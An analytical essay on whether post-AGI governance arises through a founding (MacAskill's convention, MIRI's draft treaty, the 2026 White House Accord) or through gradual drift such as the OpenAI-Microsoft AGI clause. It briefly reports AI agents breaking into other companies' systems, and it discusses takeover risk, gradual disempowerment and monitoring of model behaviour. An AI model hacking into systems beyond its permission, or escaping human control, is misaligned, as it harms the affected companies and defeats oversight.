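# Founding moment or gradual drift: how governance after AGI could take shape

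## Two ways the rules could be set after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. No one has settled how the world would govern itself after AGI: who would control the systems, who would own what they produce, whether they could hold rights of their own, and which governments or companies could overrule the others. Some writers expect, or want, delegates to write the rules at a single founding event. The philosopher William MacAskill, for instance, has proposed a global drafting convention. Others expect the rules to change gradually, without a founding document, as companies and governments sign contracts, buy stakes in each other, leave default settings alone and get used to asking certain people for permission. On this view, people will notice the change only after it has happened.

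A constitutional order is the set of basic rules, written or not, that determine who may decide what and how those rules change. A founding sets the basic rules through an explicit act that can be dated, such as adopting a charter or a treaty. Drift changes them through many small steps, none of which anyone adopts as a new constitutional order. Either route can end in lock-in, where an arrangement becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Drift can be harder to reverse than a founding. For example, dependence on a single supplier that developed over ten years may be harder to undo than a charter with a working amendment clause.

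The question is pressing mainly because AI progress might be very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research, could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They set a slightly lower bar for AGI, which has to outperform at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, so once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would start growing at roughly the AI rate. The argument assumes these trends continue up to and beyond human parity, and they accept that fields which depend on slow or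 expensive experiments would speed up much less.

To show what an intelligence explosion would mean for institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within one year. The United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in under eight months. President Kennedy gets 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same, only sooner, but people would still think, talk and learn at the old pace. They conclude that some things, including agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. That is a good reason to attempt a founding early, and to doubt that a later one would succeed, since contracts can be signed faster than a convention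 can draft rules.

### Constitutional moments

A third idea, between the signed charter and the unnoticed change, comes from American constitutional law. In *The Living Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2007) introduces it by imagining a foreign jurist who knows the United States only from its written constitution. The jurist infers from the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended the national ban on alcohol in 1933, that Roosevelt's New Deal must have been a revolt against federal regulation. He infers from the Twenty-Second, which limits presidents to two terms, that Americans were weakening the presidency. His reasoning is sound, but it gives him a backwards picture of the twentieth century. The New Deal established an activist welfare state through statutes such as the Social Security Act and through Supreme Court rulings, without a constitutional amendment.

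Large constitutional changes in the US have bypassed the formal amendment process, partly because Article V requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. The thirteen least populous states, with about 4.5% of the population, can therefore block one. Ackerman calls such an episode of change a "constitutional moment". *A Moment for Pragmatism* describes the underlying distinction between normal politics, in which most citizens pay little attention and leave lawmaking to their representatives, and rare periods of "higher" politics, in which they take an active part and bring about constitutional change. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* gives a simplified version of the sequence. A party proposes statutes that the constitution, as courts then read it, does not permit. Voters put the party in power, it enacts its programme, and the opposition leaves the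 programme in place when it returns to office.

Ackerman writes that such lawmaking is "never a matter of a single moment." He estimates that it takes a decade or two, from the first signal by a leading institution to the legal texts that consolidate the result. In the civil rights era, the signal was the Supreme Court's 1954 school desegregation ruling, and the texts were the major statutes of the 1960s.

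He also complicates the standard example of a founding, the US Constitution. In 1787, the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to approve any change. The delegates at Philadelphia declared that nine were enough, and they bypassed the existing state governments by demanding special ratifying conventions. North Carolina and Rhode Island voted no, and the new government started work in 1789 without them. After the Civil War, Congress kept Southern states out until they consented to the Fourteenth Amendment. The New Republic's *New Deals* summarises the claim as being that each of the three American constitutional regimes began by breaking the law on how to change the constitution. So even a founding with a date, a text and signatures may owe its authority to people going along with it afterwards.

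*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a 2025 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum by an author who writes as "atb", extends the phrase to AI. atb argues that AI forces people to renegotiate the fundamental structures of society. The series opens with a thought experiment in which ten million alien refugees crash-land on Earth and cannot leave. They are similar enough to humans to live alongside them but too different for the existing rules to fit. atb gives three reasons for thinking that AI puts people in a similar position.

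The changes would be radical, because AI affects jobs, health care, education and war all at once, and AI systems will probably at some point act as independent agents with long-term goals. If some of them also turn out to have moral status, there is no ready answer to questions such as whether they should be allowed to vote. atb points out that Hobbes based his account of the state on people having roughly equal abilities, which would no longer be true in a society that included such AI systems as members.

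The changes would also be rapid. AI runs mostly on data centres, so firms don't have to rebuild their factories as they did when electricity replaced steam. Individuals can start using it without waiting for an institution, as students and lecturers already have. An intelligence explosion would make the changes even faster.

AI could also erode distributed power. Rulers today need millions of people to interpret and carry out their orders, as well as workers to sustain the economy and soldiers to fight. This dependence gives ordinary people some power over their rulers, which weakens if enough of the work is automated. In the extreme case, the result is gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses control without anyone deciding that it should. atb concedes that automation could instead raise workers' bargaining power if it complements their work.

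The third reason, a change in who needs whose cooperation, is the most important because it directly affects who can decide. Antibiotics were radical and spread quickly, but they did not change constitutional orders. Students took up chatbots within a year or two, which shows that use can spread fast but not that the basic rules will change.

atb adds a remark that matters a great deal for the choice between founding and drift. Constitutional moments may be implicit, spread over many people and places, and "momentary only in a loose sense": they can last years, decades or even centuries. The first settled communities may have gone through one, facing new questions about communal life without recognising the occasion as special. For AI, atb expects years or decades of renegotiation at least, and thinks that the urgent task is to keep that deliberation possible. (In 2025 atb would have been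 "extremely surprised" by AI as good as human experts at every intellectual task by 2030, and held that the moment could come without AGI anyway.) If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about speed, though, a deliberation that takes decades could still be in its early stages when the matters under discussion have been decided elsewhere.

In Ackerman's theory of legitimate change, a constitutional moment gets its authority from a mobilised public that argues, votes and wins. atb drops that condition and uses the term for any period when people renegotiate the basic rules, whether or not anyone says so or writes it down. This broader sense fits AI better. By Ackerman's test, though, rules that arrived through a series of unnoticed contract terms would have no popular authority, however firmly established they were.

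### Four kinds of gradual change

Political scientists have studied how rules change without a founding, and the most useful account for this purpose is Mahoney and Thelen's 2009 book chapter, *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Its opening example is the British House of Lords. The Labour Party was founded in 1900 committed to abolishing it. Instead, a Liberal government curbed its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000, leaving a chamber with the same name but little of its old character.

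Mahoney and Thelen sort such changes into four kinds. They suggest that the kind to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can veto changes and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Likely setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules compete with the old ones and replace them | Market institutions in China and Cuba eat into state-controlled ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion |
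| Layering | Reformers add new rules on top of or beside the old | A voucher option alongside neighbourhood schools | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
| Drift (narrow sense) | The rules stay put while circumstances change their effect | Japan's ruling party declines to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Conversion | People put unchanged rules to new uses | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

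Strong vetoes block repeal and open reinterpretation, but they protect poorly against additions that leave the original rule in place, and even less well against inaction. The Japanese politicians who kept the old district boundaries did not need to win a vote to give rural areas more weight, because that happened as people moved to the cities. In the same way, the effect of a law that assumes a human official makes each decision could change if agencies gradually hand the decisions to AI and legislators leave the wording alone.

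From here on, "drift" covers all four kinds, with one exception. Displacement can be abrupt, as in a revolution, and it counts as a founding when a datable, explicit act sets the new rules. The Japanese case is drift in the narrow sense.

### Five questions for each case

Real cases are rarely pure founding moments or pure gradual drift. The seven cases below range from a planned founding to change that no one decides, and the same five questions apply to each. The New Deal shows how much the answers can vary even for a single well-documented episode.

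The Supreme Court's shift on the New Deal is usually dated to 1937, when it began approving New Deal laws after Roosevelt's landslide re-election and his plan to add justices to the Court. The Wilson Quarterly's *Supreme Shifts* reports that scholars disagree about whether this was a sudden reversal or the product of a longer evolution. The Court's membership changed a little later, and by July 1941 Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine justices, according to Vladeck's *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*.

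The constitutional change of the New Deal could be credited to Justice Owen Roberts, whose switched vote in 1937 became known as "the switch in time that saved nine," to the Congress that passed the New Deal statutes, or to the voters of 1936. Ackerman credits the public. It matters who decided, because those are the people opponents would have to persuade.

If the evolutionary account is right, the rulings of 1937 confirmed a change that was already well under way. A treaty on AGI could likewise come after the ownership of chips and data centres had settled most of what its delegates thought they were negotiating. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and the chip supply chain among themselves now. The same problem affects any search for a "hinge of history", a period when the long-run future is unusually open to influence, because the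 events that shaped the outcome may have come before the visible one.

No amendment protects the New Deal settlement, so a later Congress and Court could legally dismantle it. But as Ackerman notes, even Justice Scalia, a leading opponent of the "living Constitution", accepted the settlement's broad view of federal regulatory power. Rules that are formally reversible can still be very hard to reverse in practice, and lock-in concerns this practical difficulty.

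Ackerman's critics press hardest on whether people knew at the time that they were changing the constitution. The law professor Larry Kramer, quoted in *When the People Spoke*, objects that the engaged public "was never asked to adopt the broad principles" of the new regime. John McGinnis, also a law professor, argues that people using the formal amendment process know they are making higher law because they learned about it in school. Ackerman replies in *A Third Founding* (2014) that surveys repeatedly find that only a small share of the public knows the basic rules of the political system. This weakens McGinnis's claim about the formal process, but it isn't evidence that the voters of 1936 thought they were changing their constitution.

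## A planned founding: MacAskill's proposed global convention

The most deliberate founding among the seven cases is a proposal that has not been carried out. On 26 January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* by William MacAskill, a senior research fellow there, along with companion pieces on an international AGI project and on AGI and world government. MacAskill opens the note by saying that it comes from a line of research he doesn't "currently plan to pursue further", and that it is closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications. He also points out several of its gaps. But the note specifies a trigger, a host, a length and an agenda for the convention, which makes it possible to examine in some detail what a planned founding would need.

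### The plan, step by step

MacAskill wants to define in advance the point at which an intelligence explosion begins. Benchmarks would serve as guidelines, and could cover tests of AI ability, investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision, much as the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft came to require an expert panel to check a declaration of AGI. Leaving the decision to people makes sense, because developers can train a model towards a test, and a system could reach any fixed score without research speeding up. But the decision would then depend heavily on who sits on the panel, and MacAskill doesn't say in the note who would appoint it. A panel chosen by the US president could reach a different answer from the same figures than one chosen jointly by Washington and Beijing.

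The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, for one month once the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed. During that month, it would host a drafting convention. Any other country could send delegates if it also paused, verifiably, and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them can run it. MacAskill mainly has the US, China and some European countries in mind.

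Countries other than the US would "provide input", but MacAskill expects the US would probably still make the decisions, for reasons of political feasibility. His model is the founding of the United Nations. Countries could become members partly as a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers, while the US, by his account, wrote almost all of the Charter. He considers the UN a near miss for meaningful global governance rather than a great success.

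The convention would spend the month drafting a series of multilateral treaties on matters that have little or no regulation. His examples are:

- limits on further AI development, including indirect ones such as limits on energy use, and the level of investment in AI safety
- whether many people or only a few may have superintelligent AI, and what guardrails a system needs before anyone deploys it
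- newly valuable resources on Earth, such as deuterium in the oceans for fusion and sea surface for solar power
- resources in space
- new weapons of mass destruction, and other disruptive technologies such as very advanced persuasion or surveillance
- ways to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police, and to give people economic power once their labour is obsolete
- what rights digital beings have, and which kinds of AI system people may create
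- problems that nobody has thought of yet

Several of these treaties would serve the purpose of a constitution, though none would be called one. Rules on digital beings would determine who counts as a member of society, and rules on automated armies would help determine who can overrule an elected government. MacAskill would handle these subjects together because rapid progress would put many of them on the political agenda at about the same time, one treaty could interfere with another, and a single convention could take up problems that nobody had foreseen.

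A month is very little time for all this. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the UN Charter, even though it started from a draft that the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had worked out at Dumbarton Oaks the year before. MacAskill answers that the delegates could extend the convention and that they would arrive prepared. He says people often do most of the work of drafting a new country's constitution well before the meeting. Scheduling a convention would give think tanks and governments a reason to write treaty texts ahead of time.

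In that case, the delegates would spend the month choosing among existing texts. The people who wrote those texts, or who decided which ones the delegates considered, might have the most influence over the result. The founding would still have a date, but anyone who got involved only then would have missed much of the debate.

### Why he wants a date

MacAskill's central argument is more about politics than AI. AI development would otherwise speed up gradually, and there would be no particular day when a president had to act. His plan creates a "step-change" by having someone announce that the intelligence explosion has begun. He thinks such an announcement would be easier for politicians to act on and for civil society to rally around.

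Mahoney and Thelen's account of gradual change suggests why a trigger with an advance commitment could work. In the narrow kind of drift, those who benefit from the status quo get their way by doing nothing. With the commitment in place, a government that wants to carry on as before has to break a public promise once the panel declares that the trigger has been met.

The threshold should come early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of takeover or another catastrophe, and that no country has become far more powerful than all the others. The leading country then still has reasons to bargain, because a rival can threaten to steal model weights or algorithmic insights, a supplier can refuse to deliver essential equipment, and a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate. But the threshold should also come late enough that leaders can see an explosion approaching within their normal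 planning period, and that negotiators can use AI to help them deliberate. MacAskill expects this help to be much better than what was available when he wrote.

Whether such a window exists depends on the order in which AI acquires skills, which the note doesn't cover. If AI becomes a good adviser on treaties some years before it can do AI research, the window is wide. If it learns to do AI research first, one country could pull far ahead while negotiators still had only mediocre AI help, and no date would satisfy both conditions.

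MacAskill also suggests a way to put pressure on a reluctant government. Machine learning researchers could form a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists", whose members would continue their research after the threshold only if the US kept to the plan. This looks like one of the weaker parts of the proposal, because the threshold marks roughly the point at which AI starts to take over AI research, so the union would strike just as its members were becoming replaceable. They would have more leverage earlier, when they could press the US to commit to the plan.

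The delegates could extend the convention beyond the month. They could also postpone particular points of lock-in, for example by restricting who may take resources in space, which would keep some large decisions open even if AI development resumed on schedule. A third option, which MacAskill doesn't mention, is to adopt provisional rules with a duty to negotiate replacements, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did in 1964.

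### Objections and replies

The leading country has a reason not to pause, since it might gain all the power by continuing. MacAskill replies that a pause lowers the risk that other countries will steal its models, interrupt its supply chain or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion, because they are in power now and might not be afterwards. He thinks leaders act on ideology as well as national interest, so they might be willing to give up a small part of an enormous gain in wealth.

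Leaders' unease about AI could make them more or less willing to support a convention. A president who fears that AI will undermine him might welcome one, or might decide that he is safest controlling the technology alone.

If the convention meets and the intelligence explosion then gives the US overwhelming power, nothing would force the US to keep to the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might do so anyway, and that the negotiators could build in guarantees, such as an agreement that further AI development has to go through an international collaboration. That might well work, because partners who help run the project would have some power to stop it, but it would require far more of the US than the rest of the plan. MacAskill is open to giving other countries more than the right to provide input, but he says this would be much less politically feasible, and he treats that as decisive.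 So the version the US is most likely to accept is also the one it could most easily ignore afterwards. The note doesn't resolve this problem, which seems bigger than any of the gaps about timing.

MacAskill writes that a global federation to prevent another world war probably seemed an excellent plan in the 1910s, but that the League of Nations and the UN both turned out "pretty toothless". He thinks conditions are better now, because the Western powers are close allies with far more economic and military strength than any rival, and because they distrust China considerably less than they distrusted the Soviet Union after 1945. He puts more hope in specific treaties, which have done better, and names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Marrakesh Agreement that established the World Trade Organization, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But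 their negotiators had more than a month, and the trade round that ended in the Marrakesh Agreement ran from 1986 to 1994.

The plan also depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If it were very fast, the delegates would meet after the important things had already happened, and if it were very slow, ordinary politics could handle the issues without them. MacAskill's best guess is a medium speed, with AI progress ramping up over several months or a few years. He considers an explosion that takes days or weeks very unlikely, and adds that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed. If progress is slow, he sees no significant downside to meeting anyway.

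The only commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the note disputes that. People might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers that build up through gradual progress. Or the panel might declare one too early because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was clearly not exploding. The commenter adds that most people, including world leaders, do not think an explosion is inevitable, and that many would see such a treaty as a waste of time. Some countries, however, might make larger concessions because they expect never to have to honor them.

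In his note, MacAskill only partly answers the worry about waiting. He writes that the convention would not replace earlier conferences on the same subjects, but a government that wanted to put off a hard decision could still point to the convention as a reason. An early declaration would do little harm, since it would only delay development by a month and require a long meeting, unless nobody took a second declaration seriously afterwards. The commenter's most interesting point is the one about concessions, because it gives a reason to seek signatures soon. A government that doubts the explosion will ask for little in return for its promise, but it may also be the first to look for a way out when the panel asks it to keep that promise.

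MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative is to write substantive rules as soon as possible and skip the "buck-passing". Even fairly minimal rules might be enough to discourage racing and theft. But he prefers to wait until AI assistance is better, it is clearer what is coming and more people are worried. He also expects that scheduling a convention would lead to more regulation before it meets.

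### A draft agreement that would not wait

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that waiting is a mistake. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft an agreement that would halt AI progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research. Their main fear is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping until somebody knows how.

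| | MacAskill's convention | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When a panel declares that an intelligence explosion is beginning | As soon as leaders are willing, before AI can automate AI research |
| Who decides | Probably the US, with input from countries that also pause | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China |
| What stops | Frontier AI development in the US and in any country that wants to attend | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, worldwide |
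| Duration | One month, which the delegates could extend | Until the danger has passed, potentially decades |
| State of the text | An outline | A full draft with commentary |

The agreement would limit the computation used to train AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without either. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would ban new runs on the scale of models people were already using, though they could keep the existing ones. To check compliance, coalition countries would locate AI chips and inspect how owners use them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

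Limits on computation alone would not stay effective for long, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower limit could match what a run at the upper limit achieves today, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The draft therefore also prohibits a narrow set of AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

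Two of their arguments count against MacAskill's threshold. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a panel that waits for signs of an intelligence explosion could act too late. And once somebody has trained a system that can substantially automate AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, because governments would also have to control who runs the system and what for, which takes more invasive measures. Waiting also gives chips time to spread to more places and governments time to build secret facilities. On this account, MacAskill's delegates would meet after controlling AI had become much harder.

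Scher and colleagues are also wary of relying on early AGI for help. They warn that the first AGIs may be neither aligned nor controllable, so using them to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to share human aims, would be risky. Delegates who let such systems draft treaty clauses would run a similar risk. However, Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, which helps MacAskill's case because it leaves ample time for a one-month pause.

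The obvious drawback of the MIRI plan is the power it would give governments to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the default is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so although theirs is the strictest founding proposed, they would build up to it in small steps, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures, as past arms control agreements did.

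### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

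The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
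- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The wording about hacking was a response to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Some industry leaders had also suggested slowing frontier development, as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports, but the four layers do not include a slowdown.

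No court could enforce the accord. Its signatories say only that it "may make sense" to write the steps into law over time. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the document doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measure different things. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

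The accord has the date, text and signatures of a founding, but it sets no threshold, requires no pause, and doesn't change who may decide what. No other country took part. It declares every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which was roughly their position before they signed. Zuckerberg's description of it as a starting point for industry-wide standards seems fairer than Trump's.

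A voluntary commitment could still change the rules, though more slowly. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A developer that skipped an outside audit might one day have to explain to a judge why it did less than its competitors had promised. The commitment would then have become close to an obligation without any legislature voting on it, which is a form of layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense.

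Washington has since mainly created new bodies rather than new rules. Days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the force had started work on a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. It will coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors would mostly apply existing law, so this task force also leaves the basic rules unchanged.

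### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

MacAskill's convention needs China to pause and attend, and MIRI's agreement needs it as a co-founder. The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026. The subject came up in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. On 25 September the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

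The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Before the trip, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. The incident channel from September had evidently not yet been set up in November.

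Two results came out of Shenzhen, and neither has a published text. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, since superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would work them out or how they would apply. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said publicly how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

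The Chinese account is compatible with this but no more specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

An unwritten understanding like this can erode without anyone breaking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still be "involved" in each decision, so the rule would formally hold even though the software was in effect making the decisions.

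Trump's other statements that week make a pause look unlikely. He said at the summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Back in Washington he described the US and China as the only leading players, with the US ahead, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted from CBS News in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He also said he wanted to sell China only older chips. These statements illustrate the objection about incentives, since a leader who believes the winner takes everything has little reason to give up even a month.

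He has nevertheless accepted the idea of shared limits with one rival, which is some progress. The arrangement's membership looks more like MIRI's two-country council than MacAskill's wider convention, but it has none of the substance of MIRI's proposal. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

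### Has the threshold already passed?

MacAskill's panel would have had a hard time in 2026. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted by Lockwood that AI was speeding up the development of AI "month by month", and that one generation of AI might be autonomously building the next in only one to two years. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a full day to say hello.

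Other forecasts put the change later. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. By November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this could not wait until 2027. Her position is close to MIRI's and leaves no role for a panel.

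Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. If the start is when AI writes most of the code at leading companies, then by Amodei's June account it has already happened. If it is when an AI can build its successor without human help, his January essay put that a year or two away. A panel might also look for the broad acceleration of technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. That acceleration would probably show up last in economic statistics, perhaps well after the point when, by MacAskill's reasoning, threats against the leading country could still be effective.

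The US government has meanwhile made the vocabulary less useful for the purpose. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, as Arnold & Porter explains, the two terms have the same legal meaning, so even a spam filter can officially count as superintelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a federal definition. Only Congress could enact it, and the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. A definition based on capability would give the government something like a threshold, but the order attaches no pause or convention to it.

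## The AGI clause in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract, 2019-2026

MacAskill's convention would start when a panel declares that an intelligence explosion has begun. OpenAI and Microsoft put a similar trigger into a commercial contract in 2019. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology. The companies reportedly rewrote the clause in 2023. They rewrote it in 2025 and dropped it in April 2026, before anyone had used it.

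### Leaving AGI to the nonprofit

OpenAI adopted its charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. In it, OpenAI promises to ensure that all of humanity benefits from AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later it needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced on 22 July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider, and that OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

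In the same announcement, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one human. This differs from the charter's definition, which might cover software that did most office work better than the people now doing it but was not a world expert in anything.

Neither the charter nor the announcement named anyone who would decide when AGI had been attained. OpenAI later wrote on its website, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023, that the nonprofit's board would decide. The board then had six members. Once it determined that a system was AGI, that system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had agreed to leave "AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Besides dividing up revenue, the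 clause resembled a constitutional provision, because it reserved the most powerful technology for a board with a duty to humanity.

The 2019 deal gave OpenAI computing power without giving Microsoft rights to AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. GeekWire found in filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the real money to come from selling cloud computing.

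The board was less independent than this arrangement required. On 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before Altman did. Four days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two colleagues discussed candidates for a new board with Altman by text message and rejected some of them. Altman returned that evening. After that, any decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI would have fallen to board members whom Microsoft had helped to vet.

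### A $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in terms of profit. According to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, AGI would exist for the purposes of the companies' 2023 agreement only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

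Microsoft was one of those early investors, so the test protected it well: the clause could take effect only when OpenAI was able to pay Microsoft its full return. Even with a dollar figure, somebody would have had to make a forecast, because the figure applied to what the systems were able to earn. A company could also earn $100 billion from a very good product that nobody would call AGI.

Neither company included this test in its public announcements of the terms, and accounts conflict on what would have happened after AGI. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, writes that a board declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The 2019 contract became public during the Musk trial. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI in nearly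 the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

### A panel to check the declaration

By 2025 each company had leverage over the other. OpenAI needed to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission alongside profit, because a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft had an effective veto over changes to the for-profit's structure because it had supplied 85% of the money from the limited partners in 2019. OpenAI could declare AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so early, based on one impressive model (Fortune, 2025).

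They settled on 28 October 2025, and both companies published the terms (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft supported the conversion and would hold roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

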